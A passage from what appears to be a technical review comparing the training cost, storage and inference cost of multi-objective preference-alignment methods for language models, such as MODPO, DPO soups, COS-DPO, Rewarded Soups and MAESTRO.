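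The remaining time is about 1,900 seconds per network, 43% more than with the weighted loss. MODPO can therefore take longer to train than DPO, even without the margin models. With language models, a developer can reduce the extra time by scoring the logged responses once and reusing the scores at every weight.

Panacea also has a DPO version that covers all the preference weights with one model. Lee and colleagues reimplemented Panacea to maximise the expected weighted reward, so the 20.37 hours in their comparison don't measure the DPO version's training time. An offline run should take fewer GPU hours, but how many fewer would depend on the adapter design and the number of epochs.

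A fair comparison should give offline training and PPO the same number of runs. The next table gives the estimated GPU time to train for eleven trade-offs between two objectives, measured in units of one ordinary offline run. A PPO run takes 3.45 units.

| Training | One run per weight | One run per objective, then averaging | One run for all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 11 (MODPO, without margin models) | 2 (DPO soups) | 1 (COS-DPO) |
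| PPO | 38 | 6.9 (Rewarded Soups) | 3.3 (MAESTRO) |

Offline training's advantage over PPO is roughly the same in every column. But switching from one run per weight to a single run cuts GPU hours by a factor of about eleven, much more than switching from PPO to offline training does. So a developer who needs many trade-offs should first decide whether one model can serve them all.

### Storage and inference

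He and colleagues call MODPO storage-intensive because it needs a separate model for each preference weighting, but adapters greatly reduce the storage needed. A full 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so eleven copies take 154 GB. Each adapter in Zhou and colleagues' experiments has about 67 million parameters and takes 0.13 GB, so eleven adapters take 1.5 GB in addition to one shared copy of the model.

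Serving many weights is a little harder because users with different weights need different adapters, so the server must switch between them or apply several within one batch. A user who asks for a weight the developer didn't train for either gets the nearest available model or waits for another training run.

Rewarded Soups and DPO soups store only one adapter or model per objective, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one. MOD runs every model at every token to combine their predictions, which roughly doubles the computation for each response when there are two objectives.

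MAESTRO and COS-DPO each use a single stored model that can serve any weighting of the objectives immediately. MAESTRO's instructions add fewer than 60 words to each prompt when there are two objectives, and COS-DPO adds eight prefix tokens. The extra compute is small unless the prompts are very short.

Best-of-n sampling needs no training of the language model, but it requires more computation at inference. In the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues generated 64 or 128 responses to each prompt. This can make sense for a small number of prompts, but for a model with many users, the extra sampling would soon take more GPU hours than training a MODPO or PPO model.
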